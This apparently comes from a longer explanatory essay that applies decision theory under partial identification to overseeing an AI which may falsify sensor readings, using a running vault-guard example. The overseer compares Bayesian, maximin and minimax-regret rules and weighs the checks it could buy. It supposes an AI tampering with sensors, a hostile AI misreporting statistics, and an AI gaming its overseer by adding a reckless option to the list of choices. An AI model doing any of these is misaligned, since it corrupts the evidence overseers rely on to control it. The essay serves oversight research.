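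Most conclusions depend on more than one assumption. The owner might also worry that future nights will be more dangerous than those on record. If a share λ of the readings hides losses and the true safety rate then falls by d, the future rate is still above 80% as long as λ + d is less than 10 percentage points. If 4% of the readings hide losses, for example, the future rate stays above 80% as long as the true rate falls by less than 6 points. The line λ + d = 10 is the *breakdown frontier*, which separates the combinations of assumptions that guarantee the conclusion from those that don't.

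Masten and Poirier applied this to data on how having been a child soldier in Uganda affected people's later wages. The two assumptions were that becoming a child soldier was as good as random and that each person would have had the same rank in the wage distribution either way. The conclusions were fairly robust to relaxing the assumption about ranks alone, but after even a small departure from randomness they became much more sensitive to both assumptions. A researcher who wanted to strengthen the conclusions would therefore do best to study how people became child soldiers.

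### An approval with two possible values

Suppose the owner has to decide whether the AI should guard the vault for another 300 nights or whether to hire human guards. Compared with hiring guards, using the AI gains the owner 1 unit on a night when the diamond stays safe and loses 4 units on a night when it doesn't. The expected value of a night with the AI is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only if p is above 80%. It is +0.5 in Vault A and −1.0 in Vault B.

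Sometimes the identified set is enough to decide. If at most 5% of the readings hide losses, p is at least 85% and the owner should approve. If the sensor showed "safe" on only 75% of nights and gave no false alarms, the owner should refuse, however much the AI tampers. But if up to 30% of the readings may hide losses, instead of 5%, p could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the right decision depends on where in that range it falls.

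Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares three rules for such cases.

### Stating a prior

A Bayesian owner gives each possible safety rate a probability and chooses the option with the highest expected value. If the only possibilities are Vault A, with probability π, and Vault B, a night with the AI is worth

0.5π − 1.0(1 − π) = 1.5π − 1.

The owner should approve if π is above two thirds. An owner who thinks Vault A is nineteen times as likely as Vault B would approve, and one who thinks they are equally likely would refuse. An owner who thinks all rates from 60% to 90% are equally likely would also refuse, because the average, 75%, is too low.

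These owners will still disagree after more readings. When nobody can defend a particular prior, Manski looks for other decision rules. This problem is serious for a new type of AI, because there may be no record of how often similar systems have tampered.

*Positive tails and normative dogs*, a commentary on Manski's proposals for medical decisions, defends the Bayesian approach. It argues that subjective judgement is unavoidable, so people who decide for others should make their judgements explicit and open to challenge. Even a 30% limit on tampering is a judgement that could be wrong, and a Bayesian can assign a probability to the limit being correct.

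An owner with a prior can also calculate how much a check is worth. Suppose a check would reveal for certain which vault it is. An owner who thought the vaults equally likely would refuse without the check. With it, that owner would have a 50% chance of finding Vault A and gaining 150 units over the 300 nights, so the check would be worth up to 75 units. It would be worth only 15 units to the owner who thinks Vault A nineteen times as likely as Vault B, because that owner would approve anyway and the check would rarely change the decision.

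### Preparing for the worst

Under the worst-case rule, or *maximin*, the owner chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. Approving could lose 300 units and refusing loses nothing, so the owner refuses.

This needs no prior, and it limits the damage if the AI has tampered. There is also a reason to be pessimistic here that doesn't apply to most medical or economic decisions. An AI that searches for plans with good predicted readings may be especially likely to find plans whose readings are misleading.

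The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that the worst-case rule was "ultra-pessimistic". According to Manski's lecture *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Savage thought it could lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they had. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves a similar result: in a large class of problems, someone who chooses a worst-case policy before seeing the data will keep to the status quo whatever the data turn out to be.

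The vault's owner faces a simple version of this problem. With a limit of 30%, even a sensor that always showed "safe" would guarantee a safety rate of only 70%, so the owner would refuse whatever the record showed. The owner would also turn down a perfect check that cost 10 units, because it might reveal Vault B and leave the owner 10 units worse off than refusing immediately.

### Limiting regret

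*Regret* is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the circumstances. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Nights the owner approves | Result in Vault A | Result in Vault B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 150, in Vault A |
| 100 | +50 | −100 | 100, in either vault |
| All 300 | +150 | −300 | 300, in Vault B |

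If the choice is all or nothing, the owner refuses, because the largest regret from wrongly refusing is 150, while the largest from wrongly approving is 300. If the owner can divide the nights between the AI and human guards, the best choice is to give the AI a third of them. Manski's formula for this share divides the largest regret from wrongly refusing by the sum of the two regrets: 150/(150 + 300) = 1/3. In this example, the share also equals the fraction of the identified set that lies above the required 80%.

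Manski recommends this rule because its result is never very far from the best possible one. It gives some weight to the benefits of an honest AI, which the worst-case rule ignores, and it doesn't require a prior. Splitting the nights also keeps the owner from making the same mistake on all 300.

*Positive tails and normative dogs* replies that minimax regret has a hidden prior, because it leads to the same choice as maximising expected value at the midpoint of the range, as a uniform prior would. This is correct for the all-or-nothing decision, where the midpoint is 75% and the owner would refuse under both rules. But the rules give different answers when the owner can approve some nights and refuse others. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would still refuse all 300, while an owner using minimax regret would approve 100.

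Herman Chernoff raised another objection in 1954, that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision between the others. Suppose the AI also offers to guard three identical vaults, which would gain 450 units if they are like Vault A and lose 900 if they are like Vault B. The largest regret from refusing is now 450, because the owner might miss the gain from three vaults. The largest regret is still 300 for approving one vault, and it is 900 for approving all three. An owner who would have refused therefore now approves one vault. An AI that draws up its overseer's list of options could exploit this by including a reckless proposal.

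The rule also always approves some of a divisible set of cases while there is any chance that approval is right. With no limit on tampering, p could be anything from 0 to 90%, and the owner would still approve a ninth of the nights. If false alarms were also possible, a 30% limit on tampering would give a range of 60% to 100%, and the approved share would rise from a third to a half. That increase is hard to accept, because the owner would know less about the sensor.

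Statistical theory doesn't settle which rule is best. It usually eliminates some rules as *inadmissible*, meaning that another rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. But Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their class of problems, partial identification makes every rule admissible. When the identified set is wide enough, there can also be infinitely many minimax regret rules that recommend different actions for the same data. All of these rules sometimes randomise, so Montiel Olea and colleagues single out the one that randomises least often.

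### Giving the AI a limited share of cases

Approving some of the nights has a more general justification that doesn't depend on minimax regret. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a person who decides how much information to give an AI that may be helpful or hostile. In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient gains 1 if the patient needs it and loses 1 otherwise. The AI sees an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and it reports how common the need for treatment is in each group.

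At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, for an average gain of 0.4. At worst, nobody in the larger group needs treatment, but a hostile AI claims that two thirds of them do and that nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the known total of 40%, so the person believes it and treats the whole larger group, for an average loss of 0.6.

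Checking the report against known totals can't prevent this, but limiting the AI's influence can reduce the damage. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% of patients to get the wrong treatment. Limiting the AI's influence also reduces the benefits of a helpful AI. In the vault, each additional night with the AI improves the result by 0.5 units in Vault A and worsens it by 1 unit in Vault B. An owner who gives fixed weights to the best and worst results will therefore usually approve either all the nights or none.

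Manski suggests that people who split their cases can also learn from the results and adjust the shares over time. He has proposed such a system for drug approval, in which doctors could use a new drug more widely as evidence for it grew. For the vault, this would work only if the owner found out what really happened on the approved nights.

Splitting cases may also seem unfair when the cases are people. Manski answers that a random split gives everyone the same chance of each treatment, although similar patients still receive different treatments.

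### Marschak's maxim

The owner of the vault doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above 80%. Many decisions require only certain combinations of a model's parameters, and these are often easier to identify than the parameters themselves. The economist Jacob Marschak made this point in 1953. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, uses the name *Marschak's maxim* for the principle that researchers should answer a well-defined question with as few assumptions as possible.

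In the solar plant example, the owner needed data on sunshine to find that an hour of AI control added 3 units of real output and 2 of falsification. But if AI control costs nothing, the owner only needs to know whether it raises output. The gauge that the AI can't reach rises by 1.5 for each hour of control, so output must rise too, whatever the gauge's scale. The owner can decide to keep the AI without using sunshine or assuming anything about how it affects the meter. But if an hour of AI control costs as much as 2 units of output are worth, the owner needs to know the scale.

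The maxim also requires that the quantity stay the same after the decision, which is doubtful for a safety rate if approval ends inspections.

### What an overseer should report

An overseer who relies on sensor readings should state the most tampering they assume is possible and the evidence for that limit. For the vault, the evidence might be access records showing that the AI could alter the readings on at most 30% of nights, provided the AI can't also alter those records. Horowitz and Manski quote a statistics textbook's estimate that 1–10% of routine data are grossly wrong, but this would be poor evidence because it describes accidental errors.

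The overseer should then report the breakdown point. Here it is 10%, well below the assumed limit of 30%, so the readings don't guarantee that approval is worthwhile. To get that guarantee, the overseer needs a check that reduces the possible amount of tampering or directly raises the lower limit on p. The following table compares four options using made-up costs.

| Check | Cost in units | Possible values of p afterwards | Reduction in the range per unit of cost |
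|---|---|---|---|
| Another 1,000 readings | 5 | 60% to 90% | None |
| A second camera that the same fake can fool | 10 | 60% to 90% | None |
| A lock that limits the AI's access to the sensor to 15% of nights | 15 | 75% to 90% | 1.0 points |
| Opening the vault after 26 randomly chosen "safe" readings and finding the diamond each time | 26 | 80% to 90%, with 95% confidence | 0.8 points |

The lock narrows the range most relative to its cost, but it leaves the lower limit below 80%. The inspections cost more but could settle the decision. If they find the diamond every time, the owner can approve with reasonable confidence, and if they find the vault empty after several "safe" readings, the owner has good reason to refuse. The overseer should therefore first look for checks that could change the decision, and then compare their costs. The overseer should also consider a detector that reads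 the AI's internal activity, but only if they know how much of this AI's tampering it would catch.

Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, treat this kind of choice as a decision problem of dividing a budget between cheap, unreliable data and expensive, reliable data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from AI testing. A language model that labelled test sessions as successes or failures was right 82% of the time. Combining its labels with verified ones reduced the number of verified labels by about 70%. But the testers needed 8,943 sessions to reach the required level of assurance, compared with 3,045 when every label was correct. Which method is cheaper depends on the prices of a session and a verified label.

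Sometimes a different kind of check takes much less effort than more testing. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes tampering with an AI system that no evaluator can detect, however many of its outputs they examine. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the running system with that of the approved version can reveal the change without any test sessions.

### Actions that happen only once

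These methods work best for many similar cases, none of which is a disaster by itself. Suppose the AI instead proposes a single action with the same stakes as all 300 nights together, a gain of 150 units or a loss of 300. The owner can't approve a third of it. A lottery that approves the action with probability one third has the same expected results as approving 100 nights, but it doesn't spread the risk. In the bad case, the owner has a one-third chance of losing all 300 units, instead of losing about 100 by splitting the nights. Manski makes a similar distinction between a health agency, which can divide its patients between treatments, and a doctor, who must choose one treatment for one patient.

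A limit on the share of false readings also gives little protection in a single case. An AI that can falsify only one reading in a thousand might choose the reading for the action that matters most. The owner needs a limit for the particular action being decided, such as a guarantee that the AI can tamper with at most q of the 2q + 1 sensors monitoring that action.

High stakes also make the readings less useful. If the loss from a bad outcome were 999 times the gain from a good one, approval would be worthwhile only if the success rate were above 99.9%. Even if the sensors had never shown a failure, the breakdown point would be only 0.1%. To be 95% confident of reaching the required rate, the owner would need about 3,000 verified successes from actions similar enough to the new one.

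If the action is irreversible, the owner also has to consider when to decide. An owner who refuses today can usually approve later, after another check, but can't undo an approval. Comparing only "approve" and "refuse" leaves out the option of waiting. If waiting for a decisive check would reduce the owner's payoff by 10 units, the largest regret from waiting would be 10, compared with 150 from refusing for good and 300 from approving now. The two Bayesian owners would also choose to wait, since the check is worth more than 10 units to both of them (75 to one and 15 to the other). But if the AI could fool the check, a clean result would leave the owner facing the same decision with 10 units less.
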